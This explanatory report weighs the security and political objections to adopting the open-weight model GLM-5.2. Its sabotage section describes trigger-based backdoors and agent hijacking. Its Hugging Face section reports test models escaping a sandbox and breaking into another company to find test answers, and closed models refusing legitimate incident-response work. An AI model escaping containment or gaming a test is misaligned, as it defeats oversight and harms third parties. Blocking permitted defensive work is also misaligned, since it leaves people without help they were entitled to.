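# Security and ideological objections to adopting GLM-5.2

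## What GLM-5.2 is and the three ways to run it

GLM-5.2 is a large language model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. It reads and writes only text, and Z.ai built it mainly for programming and for long jobs that take many steps with software tools. Z.ai published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its output. Anyone may download them and run the model, so GLM-5.2 is called an open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's leading GPT models are closed, which means the weights stay on servers the companies control, and customers send text in and get text back.

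Western developers adopted GLM-5.2 quickly, and people began to argue about whether they should. Critics worry that a Chinese model could leak data, contain hidden harmful behaviour or repeat state censorship, and some object on principle to building American products on a rival power's technology. Defenders reply that a copy running on an American server sends nothing to Beijing. Who is right depends partly on practical facts, such as the model's size and whose computers it runs on.

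### The company and the release

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a name it still uses in China. The Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) traces it to the Knowledge Engineering Group in the university's computer science department. The company began releasing GLM models in March 2021, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. It became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Its revenue had doubled every year since 2022 but was still only $105 million in 2025. By mid-July 2026 its market value was $65 billion, more than 600 times that revenue. It is also on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which means American exports to it need a licence.

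Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026 and published the full weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence. Willison (2026), a software developer, gives both dates in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*.

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew them. The curbs lasted until about the end of the month. Park (2026), in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*, calls the timing of Z.ai's launch deliberate. The article comes from Forkast, a site that publishes machine-written news, and offers little support for the claim. It cites a promise of "technical access without borders" on the model's download page and a staff letter about research strategy dated 11 July, almost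 a month after the launch. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, also found a Saturday launch odd. He suspected that Z.ai wanted to profit from anger at Anthropic over safeguards it had silently applied to AI researchers, rather than over the ban. Either motive is possible, but a model of this size takes more than a day to train, so the ban can at most have hurried a launch that was already close.

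### How large and how good it is

Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters (individual weights), while Willison counts 753 billion. The larger figure fits the download better, because 753 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 1.51 terabytes, the file size he reports.

The model uses only about 40 billion of those parameters for each token, the word fragment that language models read and write one at a time. In this design, called a mixture of experts, much of the network consists of separate blocks, and each token passes through a few of them. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the other blocks. The memory requirement matters for anyone who wants to run the model at home or at work.

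GLM-5.2 has a context window of one million tokens, five times that of its predecessor, GLM-5.1. The context window is the amount of text the model can process at once, and one this long can hold a large codebase.

At release, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model by most measures. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave it 51 points on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use. The next open-weight models, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had 44, and GLM-5.1 had 40. Closed models still held the top places, and a Reuters story that Hong Kong's The Standard carried in early July ranked GLM-5.2 fifth overall. It came second to Fable 5 on Code Arena's web programming leaderboard.

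CAISI was more reserved. It agreed that GLM-5.2 had probably led the open-weight field in June, but placed its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. To get there CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, on results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The method assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and takes the chance of a correct answer to be

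p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The values that best fit all the results put the models on one scale, even when they were not all run on the same tests. Lambert estimated a similar lag with a much rougher method. He judged that GLM-5.2 had crossed the threshold of usefulness in coding that Claude Opus 4.5 set on 24 November 2025, and counted 204 days (6.8 months) between the two releases.

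Z.ai's own estimate is higher, placing GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was nearly new in June, in coding. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 about tied, at 91.4% and 90.9%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. GPQA is weak evidence here because every strong model now scores around 90% on it. But GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 by less on the public programming test SWE-Bench Verified (75.3% to 87.1%) than on PortBench. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, knowingly or not, and an adopter's own code is more like a private test.

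### Where it stands now

GLM-5.2 lost its lead over the summer. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, seven points above GLM-5.2, as DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives it 55 points and the older K3 only 44. K3's score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index, so GLM-5.2's 51 from June cannot be compared with a 55 from October. The order of the models does carry over, and by December 2026 at least three open-weight models were clearly ahead of GLM-5.2. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still counted K3.1 Pro among the strongest open-weight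 models, 11 or 12 points behind the best closed ones.

There are still reasons to use GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August under a custom licence, which IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes as requiring a security review from very large companies that want to sell the model as a service. Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) reports that when GLM-5.4 reached Z.ai's coding subscribers on 23 November, the company was still withholding the weights until it had finished "necessary safety hardening". That left GLM-5.2 as the strongest GLM model under a plain MIT licence. It is also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up 5.6 terabytes at the same precision.

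### Three ways to run it

An adopter (a company, developer or public body that uses GLM-5.2 or builds a product on it) can use the model through Z.ai, rent it from another company, or run it on its own computers. The weights are the same or nearly the same in each case, but the computers have different owners, and most of the security argument is about that difference.

**Z.ai's own service.** Z.ai offers a chat page, a coding subscription and an API (a paid connection that sends a user's text to a model on someone else's servers). Setup takes minutes. Everything the user types, and any files a coding tool sends with it, goes to the company in Beijing.

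**A Western host.** Since the weights are public, any company with enough hardware can run GLM-5.2 and sell access through its own API. Artificial Analysis listed eight such hosts the day after the weights came out, including the American firms Fireworks and Baseten. NVIDIA runs a trial service under its own terms, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. Switching is easy. Lambert connected Fireworks' copy to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and worked with it much as he would with Claude. His one complaint was that the tool sometimes tried to send images, which GLM-5.2 cannot read, and this broke the session.

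Some hosts other than Z.ai are also Chinese, including SiliconFlow, which is on the same list of eight. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, includes Z.ai among its providers for this model, so a customer there who wants to keep text away from Beijing has to choose the provider as well as the model.

**Self-hosting** means downloading the weights and running the model on hardware the adopter controls, whether owned or rented. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers, sending nothing to Z.ai's API or any other host. It warned that tests through Z.ai's or another host's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards, because a host can add filters or change settings.

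Self-hosting also lets an adopter fine-tune the model as they wish, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Z.ai's repository lists two software tools for this. Some of the hosts also sell fine-tuning, so it is rarely a sufficient reason to buy machines.

### The hardware sum

The obstacle to self-hosting is memory. All the weights have to sit in the fast memory of the processing chips while the model runs, and Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of it. The full-precision weights come to 1,510 gigabytes:

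1,510 ÷ 141 ≈ 10.7

That makes eleven chips at the least. Servers of this class usually hold eight, so in practice an adopter needs two whole servers.

Most operators therefore round the weights. Z.ai publishes a second version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the total to about 755 gigabytes:

755 ÷ 141 ≈ 5.4

Six chips could hold that, with little to spare. The model also needs memory for conversations, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 370 for this. The standard recipe from vLLM, a widely used free program for running language models, therefore splits the 8-bit version across eight chips in one server. Dell's catalogue entry for that version, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists an H200 server among the suitable machines.

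Rounding to 8 bits seems to reduce the model's performance only slightly. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve the same one to its own customers, and the agency first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Rounding to 4 bits would halve the size again, to nearly 380 gigabytes, but the model would still need three H200s and be many times too large for a gaming card.

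The smallest practical installation of GLM-5.2 is a full data-centre server, with someone to keep it running. The server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, and a firm with twenty programmers would leave it idle most of the night. A host can serve hundreds of customers on the same machine and charge them by the token. Renting is therefore the obvious choice for most adopters, and self-hosting makes sense mainly for those with heavy, steady use or data that must stay on site. Even CAISI, which has the resources of the US government, ran its copy on cloud chips.

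### Who took it up

Within about three weeks, GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, according to the Reuters story in The Standard. Some experts told Reuters that Washington was partly responsible for the demand, because the curbs on Anthropic and the delayed public launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had shown foreign customers that an American model could suddenly become unavailable. The chief executive of Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, said he was "almost shocked" at how well the model wrote code.

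Park also claims that GLM-5.2 had the fastest adoption of any model Vercel tracked in 2026, and that Chinese models as a group, including GLM-5.2, passed 30% of American developer traffic on OpenRouter by the middle of the year. The article gives no number to support the Vercel claim, and both claims deserve some caution because the site is machine-written.

OpenRouter also serves an unusual part of the market, developers who shop around between models. Its rankings don't count a bank that contracts directly with Anthropic or a company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers. They are good evidence that developers wanted to try the model, but much weaker evidence that large businesses had moved their work to it.

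Reuters also found in interviews that start-ups and smaller firms were moving much faster than large corporations, which typically take several months to change AI systems. Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with companies sending some tasks to GLM-5.2 and keeping OpenAI or Anthropic for the rest. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, had heard European companies discuss the model for business use. She added that some clients and regulated industries in Europe and the United States may refuse to have a Chinese model in their systems, however good or cheap it is.

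## The case against building on GLM-5.2

Clients who refuse a Chinese model whatever its price may have different reasons, and published objections often conflate them. In July 2026 Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, ran an article arguing that Chinese open-weight models, especially GLM-5.2, are "open" only in a limited sense and risky to build on. But limited openness doesn't imply that a model is risky to build on. Claude is less open than GLM-5.2, and a great many companies build on it. The objector also needs a reason to trust Z.ai less than Anthropic with what each company keeps hidden.

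Raleigh (2026) calls cheap Chinese models a Trojan horse for "global dependency, censorship, and geopolitical leverage over the West" in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner on 22 July. She was responding to the release of Kimi K3. She notes that CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American systems, and that less than three months later the benchmarking firm Arena.ai ranked K3 first in six of seven key categories. The comparison probably exaggerates how quickly the gap narrowed, because CAISI scores models on test questions while Arena.ai ranks them by which answers people prefer. A narrowing gap still matters to her argument, because people will only come to depend on Chinese models that are good enough to use.

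Anders Corr sided with the objectors in the Epoch Times. The news site Semafor reported that a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, saw "various baskets of risk" in Chinese models, amid fears that Silicon Valley would become dependent on them. It helps to group the objections, because some would apply equally to a French or American model and others would apply to other Chinese technology, such as routers.

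| Argument | Security or values | How far it reaches | What is particular to GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adopter can't inspect how Z.ai made the model | Security | Any open-weight model without published training data, and every closed model | A suspicion that Z.ai copied two American models |
| It may leak data or sabotage work | Security | Any model whose maker or host the adopter distrusts | Its use as a coding agent with access to files and tools |
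| It may carry the Communist Party's line | Mostly values | Any Chinese model | Little |
| It arms attackers | Security, mainly other people's | Any capable open-weight model | Strong results on security tests in June |
| Its use deepens dependence on a rival state | Values and national strategy, with some business risk | Any important Chinese technology | The MIT licence, which makes adoption easy |

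### What the adopter cannot inspect

In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, Peter Burns, who directs a forum on unconventional conflict, plainly explains the distinction between open-source and open-weight models behind the Blaze thesis. He defines an open-source model as one that comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that an outsider could rebuild it from scratch. He classifies GLM-5.2 as open-weight.

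GLM-5.2 is harder to inspect than ordinary open-source software. A company that installs an open-source database can read the code or rely on others who have read it, and someone might notice a malicious line. No one can read GLM-5.2's weights that way, because they are a vast list of numbers. The nearest thing to source code would be a record of what Z.ai trained the model on and how. Without it, an adopter can test the model on the inputs it thinks to try, but has to trust Z.ai about the rest. The same is true of American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama.

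Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5 ...", according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

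The suspicion that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on another model's answers is plausible but thinly supported. The best-known accusations concern a different company, DeepSeek. Burns recounts that OpenAI and Microsoft said in January 2025 that they had evidence of DeepSeek querying ChatGPT at scale, and that OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was getting around its access restrictions. Opus 4.8 was also nearly new when GLM-5.2 came out, so Z.ai had little time to collect answers from it. "Illegal" may be too strong as well, since Burns describes a breach of OpenAI's terms of use. The training data could help settle the question, but Z.ai holds it, so a company worried about building on copied work has no good way to check.

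### Leaks and sabotage

The fear of leaks assumes that the adopter's text reaches a computer in China or one controlled by a Chinese company, and that the Chinese state can access it there. The first assumption is true for anyone who uses Z.ai's own service. Forkast lists data security among the obstacles to large American companies adopting Chinese models. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argued in Semafor that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, regardless of who made the model. If she is right, the objection applies to particular hosts, and an adopter can avoid it by choosing a different one.

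Changing the host would not remove sabotage, because the harmful behaviour would be in the weights. This is usually called a backdoor, meaning behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound code unless a file contained the name of a certain defence contractor, and then leave a security hole. If it had a network connection, it might also send files out, so data could leak even from an American server.

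The case for taking the risk of a backdoor seriously has three premises. Training can produce a backdoor, ordinary testing is unlikely to find it because the tester doesn't know the trigger, and Z.ai, or officials able to put pressure on Z.ai, might have a motive to plant one. The first two premises hold for a model from any country, so the objection depends mainly on the third. Because the argument is based on opportunity and motive, an objector can make it without having found a backdoor. The objection is also stronger against GLM-5.2 than against a chatbot, because a coding agent with permission to edit files and run commands can do damage before anyone has read its output.

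Agent hijacking is a related danger that doesn't depend on ill will from the Chinese government. An outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. NIST (2026) reported that July tests by CAISI, which is part of NIST, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

American officials have considered turning the sabotage argument into a rule. The Week's *AI*, a round-up of press comment, reports that in 2025 they discussed an executive order that would let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Few firms could honestly guarantee the security of a model whose weights nobody can interpret.

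### The party line

This objection starts with Chinese law. A July 2026 column, *America's quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution*, describes strict rules that require Chinese AI firms to uphold national security, social stability and "core socialist values". Regulators test models for compliance by asking them many awkward questions. To pass, a company has to shape its model's answers. If it does so in training, rather than with a filter on its own website, anyone who downloads the weights gets a model with the same shaped answers.

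The column's example is Miiloo, an AI doll exported from China. When American researchers asked it about the status of Taiwan, it replied that the island was an inalienable part of China. This shows that a product can carry a Communist Party position into a foreign household, but it isn't evidence about GLM-5.2. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, makes the same point on a larger scale, accusing China of using open-source AI "to implant its CCP values into global infrastructure", according to Fox News.

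This objection is mainly about values, and how much it matters depends on the job. It matters a good deal for a school that lets pupils ask GLM-5.2 about modern history, but very little for a firm that uses it to convert old code into another programming language, unless political content somehow affects the code.

Semafor argues that because the models are open, users can strip out their guardrails, including any propaganda that the Chinese government requires. Critics who warn that anyone can remove GLM-5.2's safeguards therefore can't also treat its censorship as permanent unless they explain the difference. One possible explanation is that an attacker knows exactly which refusals are in the way, while an adopter may never notice that an answer about Xinjiang has left something out. Removing a bias also takes skill and money, so a small company is likely to use the model as it comes.

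Some people would object even to a perfectly neutral GLM-5.2. They think it wrong to build an American product on the work of a company under a one-party state, much as others refuse to buy goods from a country whose government they oppose. Tests of the model's behavior can't settle that disagreement.

### A tool for attackers

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at cybersecurity investigation and finding software vulnerabilities, and cost roughly half as much to run, according to separate evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep that Axios reported in June. Both defenders and intruders can use those skills. OpenAI or Anthropic can cut off a customer who seems to be planning a break-in, but Z.ai can't cut off someone with a private copy, who can also fine-tune away the model's refusals. NIST says an open-weight model's safeguards, however strong, "can be circumvented when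 self-hosted".

Safety advocates also argue that models without guardrails could help terrorists develop biological weapons, according to Semafor, whereas closed models tend to refuse such requests. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which discusses Kimi K3 and the Chinese models behind it, says American national security officials are alarmed by the combination of coding ability, open weights, low cost and a lack of guardrails.

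The argument is about the model's openness and ability far more than its Chinese origin. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful to a criminal gang. GLM-5.2 is also no longer a special case, because stronger open-weight models are now available. The need for a data-centre server limits casual misuse a little, but it is less of an obstacle to an organised group.

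This argument is also mainly an objection to Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.2's weights, rather than to a company's decision to use the model. Z.ai has already published them, so an attacker can download them whether or not a software firm in Denver does. The argument applies to adopters only indirectly, if their business encourages similar releases or if they offer the public a model with weak safeguards.

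### Dependence on a rival

By mid-July, the top five models on OpenRouter by weekly use were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Before GLM-5.2 existed, an opinion piece in The Hill had already suggested that China might be using open technology to create global dependence on its "talent, capital and industry", and complained that American policymakers were watching the race for the most powerful model instead.

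Burns offers the most developed account of how a free model could do harm. American labs pay for training up front and expect to recover the money by charging per token, up to $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. That works only while comparable models are scarce. A free model of the same standard pushes the price down towards the cost of running the machines, and the American lab never recovers its outlay. Chinese labs can bear this, he argues, because the state subsidises them and cuts their energy costs by up to half. He likens it to dumping, or selling goods abroad below cost to ruin competitors, though published weights remain available permanently, unlike dumped steel, which eventually runs out.

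He also answers the objection that every technology eventually becomes cheap by arguing that timing matters. If margins collapsed in 2032, after the labs had earned their money back, it would be the normal ageing of an industry, but a collapse now would come in the middle of an investment boom that he puts at $7 trillion.

Two of Burns's premises look weaker than the rest. He treats GLM-5.2 as the equal of a leading closed model, yet he also accepts that Chinese models lag by about six months, a lead that American labs can still charge for. He also assumes that a Chinese lab doesn't need to earn a return, but Z.ai has shareholders who presumably expect profits at some point. Even if Burns is entirely right, one firm's decision to use GLM-5.2 would hardly affect the market. His remedy is for America to build a first-rate open-weight model, and he doesn't ask companies to pay more for closed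 ones in the meantime.

A second dependence argument is that adopters could lose bargaining power with their Chinese suppliers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares China's open models with the telephone networks that Chinese firms built abroad some twenty years ago. Ethiopia awarded enormous contracts without competition, with repayment stretching over a decade. It lost so much bargaining power that it later had to split the follow-on work between two Chinese suppliers, one of them Huawei, to regain some. According to Lawfare, the spread of Chinese models likewise offers access now in exchange for dependence later.

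The comparison with a telephone network fits GLM-5.2 only in part. A network depends on its supplier for parts and repairs, whereas a downloaded model needs nothing further from Z.ai, and the MIT licence lets an adopter keep running it indefinitely. Developers who rent access to the model can switch to another in an afternoon, though they may lose any fine-tuning they paid for. However, adopters can't secure the next version in advance.

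Beijing might restrict foreign access to GLM models. Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss possibly barring foreigners from their models, according to Forkast. The next day, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought Chinese regulation might be about to change, and named GLM-5.2 as one of the models whose progress had raised the question. The column *America's quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution* predicts that party leaders "will choose control in an instant" if openness ever clashes with national security or political power. GLM-5.3's stricter licence and the delay to GLM-5.4's weights don't prove a political decision, but they would already disappoint an adopter who had counted on a steady supply of free successors.

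The US government could also interrupt the supply. The Week quoted a prediction that the White House might soon create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models, and cited an Axios report that the administration was showing signs of considering a ban on the most advanced ones. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies wrote to the administration that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading. Even adopters who agree with the letter have to plan for the possibility that officials will not.

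## The case for using GLM-5.2

Defenders of GLM-5.2 argue that a company with its own copy of the weights depends less on its supplier than a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic does, because nobody else can change the copy, take it away or decide what it can be used for. They seldom ask anyone to trust Z.ai. The model is also cheap, which is probably reason enough for many adopters.

### Cost

At release Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5.5 was $5 and $30, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus was $5 and $25. Suppose a team's coding agent reads 10 million tokens in a week and writes 2 million:

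| Model | 10 million tokens in | 2 million tokens out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $14.00 | $8.80 | $22.80 |
| Claude Opus | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50.00 | $60.00 | $110.00 |

On these figures GLM-5.2 costs between a fifth and a quarter as much as the American models. But the three models need different numbers of tokens for the same work, which this comparison ignores. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the customer pays for the working at the output price. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis's finding that GLM-5.2 was "quite token-hungry", writing about 43,000 output tokens per task on the firm's index, more than other leading open-weight models.

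If GLM-5.2 wrote twice as much as Opus to finish the same jobs, its bill would rise to

14.00 + (2 × 8.80) = $31.60.

An agent that takes more steps usually reads more as well, because it sends its files and earlier work back to the model at each step. Doubling both input and output tokens brings GLM-5.2's bill to $45.60, nearly half the price of Opus. GLM-5.2 would need about 4.4 times as many of both to cost as much as Opus (100 ÷ 22.80). Artificial Analysis compared its token use only with that of other open-weight models, so the actual multiple for Opus is unknown. But security tests by Graphistry and Semgrep put GLM-5.2's running cost at roughly half that of leading American models, a much smaller gap than the one in list prices, and extra tokens are a likely reason.

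Artificial Analysis also compared models by cost per task, which accounts for the extra tokens. GLM-5.2 was on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other model in the comparison was both better and cheaper.

The $22.80 is also the price of Z.ai's own service. American hosts set their own prices, and self-hosting adds the cost of the server.

A low price saves little if staff have to redo the work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports results from AA-Briefcase, a test in which models produce business documents such as spreadsheets and memos. GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 on the test's Elo scale, compared with 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,587 for Fable 5. By the usual Elo formula, Opus's document would beat GLM-5.2's about 63% of the time, and Fable's would beat it about 86% of the time. A firm might accept the gap with Opus to save half its bill or more, but the gap with Fable is harder to accept for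 anything a client will see.

Even American politicians who want to limit China's influence acknowledge that Chinese models are attractively priced. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office says customers are moving to them as a "good enough" alternative, to save money and gain flexibility. It cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models, though the estimate doesn't measure how heavily they use them.

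Cheap Chinese models may also help companies that never use them. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, says these models could "apply some price pressure" on a market where every company is spending heavily. By August OpenAI had cut the price of its smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) reports that the newest version of DeepSeek V4 Flash still cost 60% less per task than Luna and scored only one point lower. June's prices are therefore out of date for anyone choosing a model today, and GLM-5.2 has to compete with cheaper Chinese models as well as with Opus.

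### Control over one's own copy

The provider of a hosted model can replace it with a newer version, adjust its filters or retire it, sometimes without the customer's knowledge. An insurer that has spent three months checking how the model reads claims would then need to check again, but might not know it. The weights of GLM-5.2 are files, and the insurer can use a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, to confirm that they haven't changed since it tested them.

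The insurer can also fine-tune GLM-5.2 on its past claims and keep the result, which no supplier can discontinue.

The same control extends to data. Shao and Graylin, like Samm Sacks, argue that what matters is who runs the server. In a discussion of the launch, one developer praised GLM because it is available from American hosts that promise to keep no customer data. Another replied that only self-hosting could guarantee this. The second developer is right, strictly speaking, but customers of OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the same kind of promise.

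Few adopters will get the full benefit of control, because most will rent the model, as even Shao and Graylin accept. A company that rents GLM-5.2 from Fireworks can't run a checksum on Fireworks' machines. It has a weaker kind of control because it can move to another host that offers the same model, whereas a customer unhappy with how Anthropic runs Claude has fewer other hosts to choose from.

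### Access that nobody can withdraw

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos in June, its customers had no copy they could keep using. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it even if Z.ai went bankrupt, China banned exports of AI models or the United States stopped all trade with Z.ai. For a business in Germany or Brazil, this may matter more than price, since it has no say in either government's decisions.

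Jie Tang, Z.ai's founder, built his launch announcement around the American restrictions. Whether or not they determined the launch date, he plainly used them to promote the model. *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, a thread that the user aloknnikhil started on the forum Hacker News, includes the full text of the announcement. Tang called the sudden restriction of leading models "deeply regrettable" and wrote that "science should be global". He said the path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, "must never be enclosed by high walls". He promised "radical openness" in response to "external blockades and restrictions".

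Tang returned to the subject in a July memo to staff, which Bloomberg saw. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* summarises his view that real safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. The memo came shortly after the Reuters report about possible Chinese limits on foreign access, so Tang was, in effect, disagreeing with his own government. He also had a commercial motive, because Z.ai's models have spread worldwide largely because they are free. Despite the memo, Z.ai withheld GLM-5.4's weights in November.

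James Marks, a retired major general who once commanded the US Army Intelligence Center, makes a military version of the argument in *there's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (Marks, 2026). He writes that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure, yet the provider of a closed model can change its algorithms, rewrite its policies or cut off access overnight. He cites complaints that Fable 5 deliberately gave AI researchers weaker help, which he sees as a private company shaping access to knowledge in its own interests. Marks argues that armed forces should instead have models they can run on their own machines, audit and adapt to a mission.

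Marks does not recommend GLM-5.2, however. He wants America to speed up development of open-weight models "built on democratic values" for itself and its allies, and to take back the lead in open models from China. His objection to closed systems would apply to a Pentagon contract with Anthropic, but he gives the Pentagon no reason to use a Chinese model.

Permanent access also protects companies that rent GLM-5.2 through a host less than those that own a copy. If the US government barred American companies from offering Chinese models, Fireworks and Baseten would have to stop offering GLM-5.2, and their customers would be in much the same position as Anthropic's customers were in June. A ban on using the models could also affect American companies that run their own copies. The files would still work, but a bank's lawyers, for example, would be unlikely to let it use them. An organization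 outside the United States that runs the model on its own server has the most secure access.

The Next Web notes that the maker can't patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so adopters who find a fault in GLM-5.2 have to fix it themselves or wait for someone else to publish a fix.

### Refusals and the Hugging Face break-in

The safeguards on closed models also block legitimate work. Marks mentions reports that Fable 5 declined basic questions about mitochondria. A programmer in the Hacker News thread complained that the model refused anything involving Ghidra, a tool security researchers use to take software apart. These refusals are mostly nuisances, but in July refusals hindered a company investigating a break-in to its own systems.

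Hugging Face, the public model library from which CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The agent then gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. It accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

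The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious signals, detected the break-in. Staff then had to explain a log of more than 17,000 events, including decoys. They used AI agents to read the whole log, work out the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. The work involved sending large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The July statement didn't name the models, but a fuller report on 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished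 in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

On 21 July, the American company OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced how often they refused requests. It had also put them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

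OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. OpenAI at first named GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model as the models involved. Its longer account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the same size as Sol.

Hugging Face was right that restrictions on models hindered the defenders more than the intruder. The attacking models had few restrictions, while the defenders couldn't get their first choice of model to read the evidence. But when Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2, it suspected that the intruder was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The intruder was using neither, so the incident isn't an example of criminals using open weights.

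The episode is better evidence that GLM-5.2 is useful to defenders than another benchmark score would be, because the model did urgent work on a real intrusion. OpenAI's August account, written from the attacking side's records, also describes one of the two flaws Hugging Face had reported, so the reconstruction was sound on at least that point. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cybersecurity skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. It also found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks, and a model that does this will usually help explain them too.

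Hugging Face reports another benefit of running GLM-5.2 in-house: no attacker data and none of the credentials in the logs left its systems. This must refer only to the work done with GLM-5.2, because Hugging Face had already sent some attack material to an outside company in the requests that Anthropic's safeguards blocked. It could have avoided sending that material if it had had a suitable model ready, and it advises other defenders to vet one before they need it.

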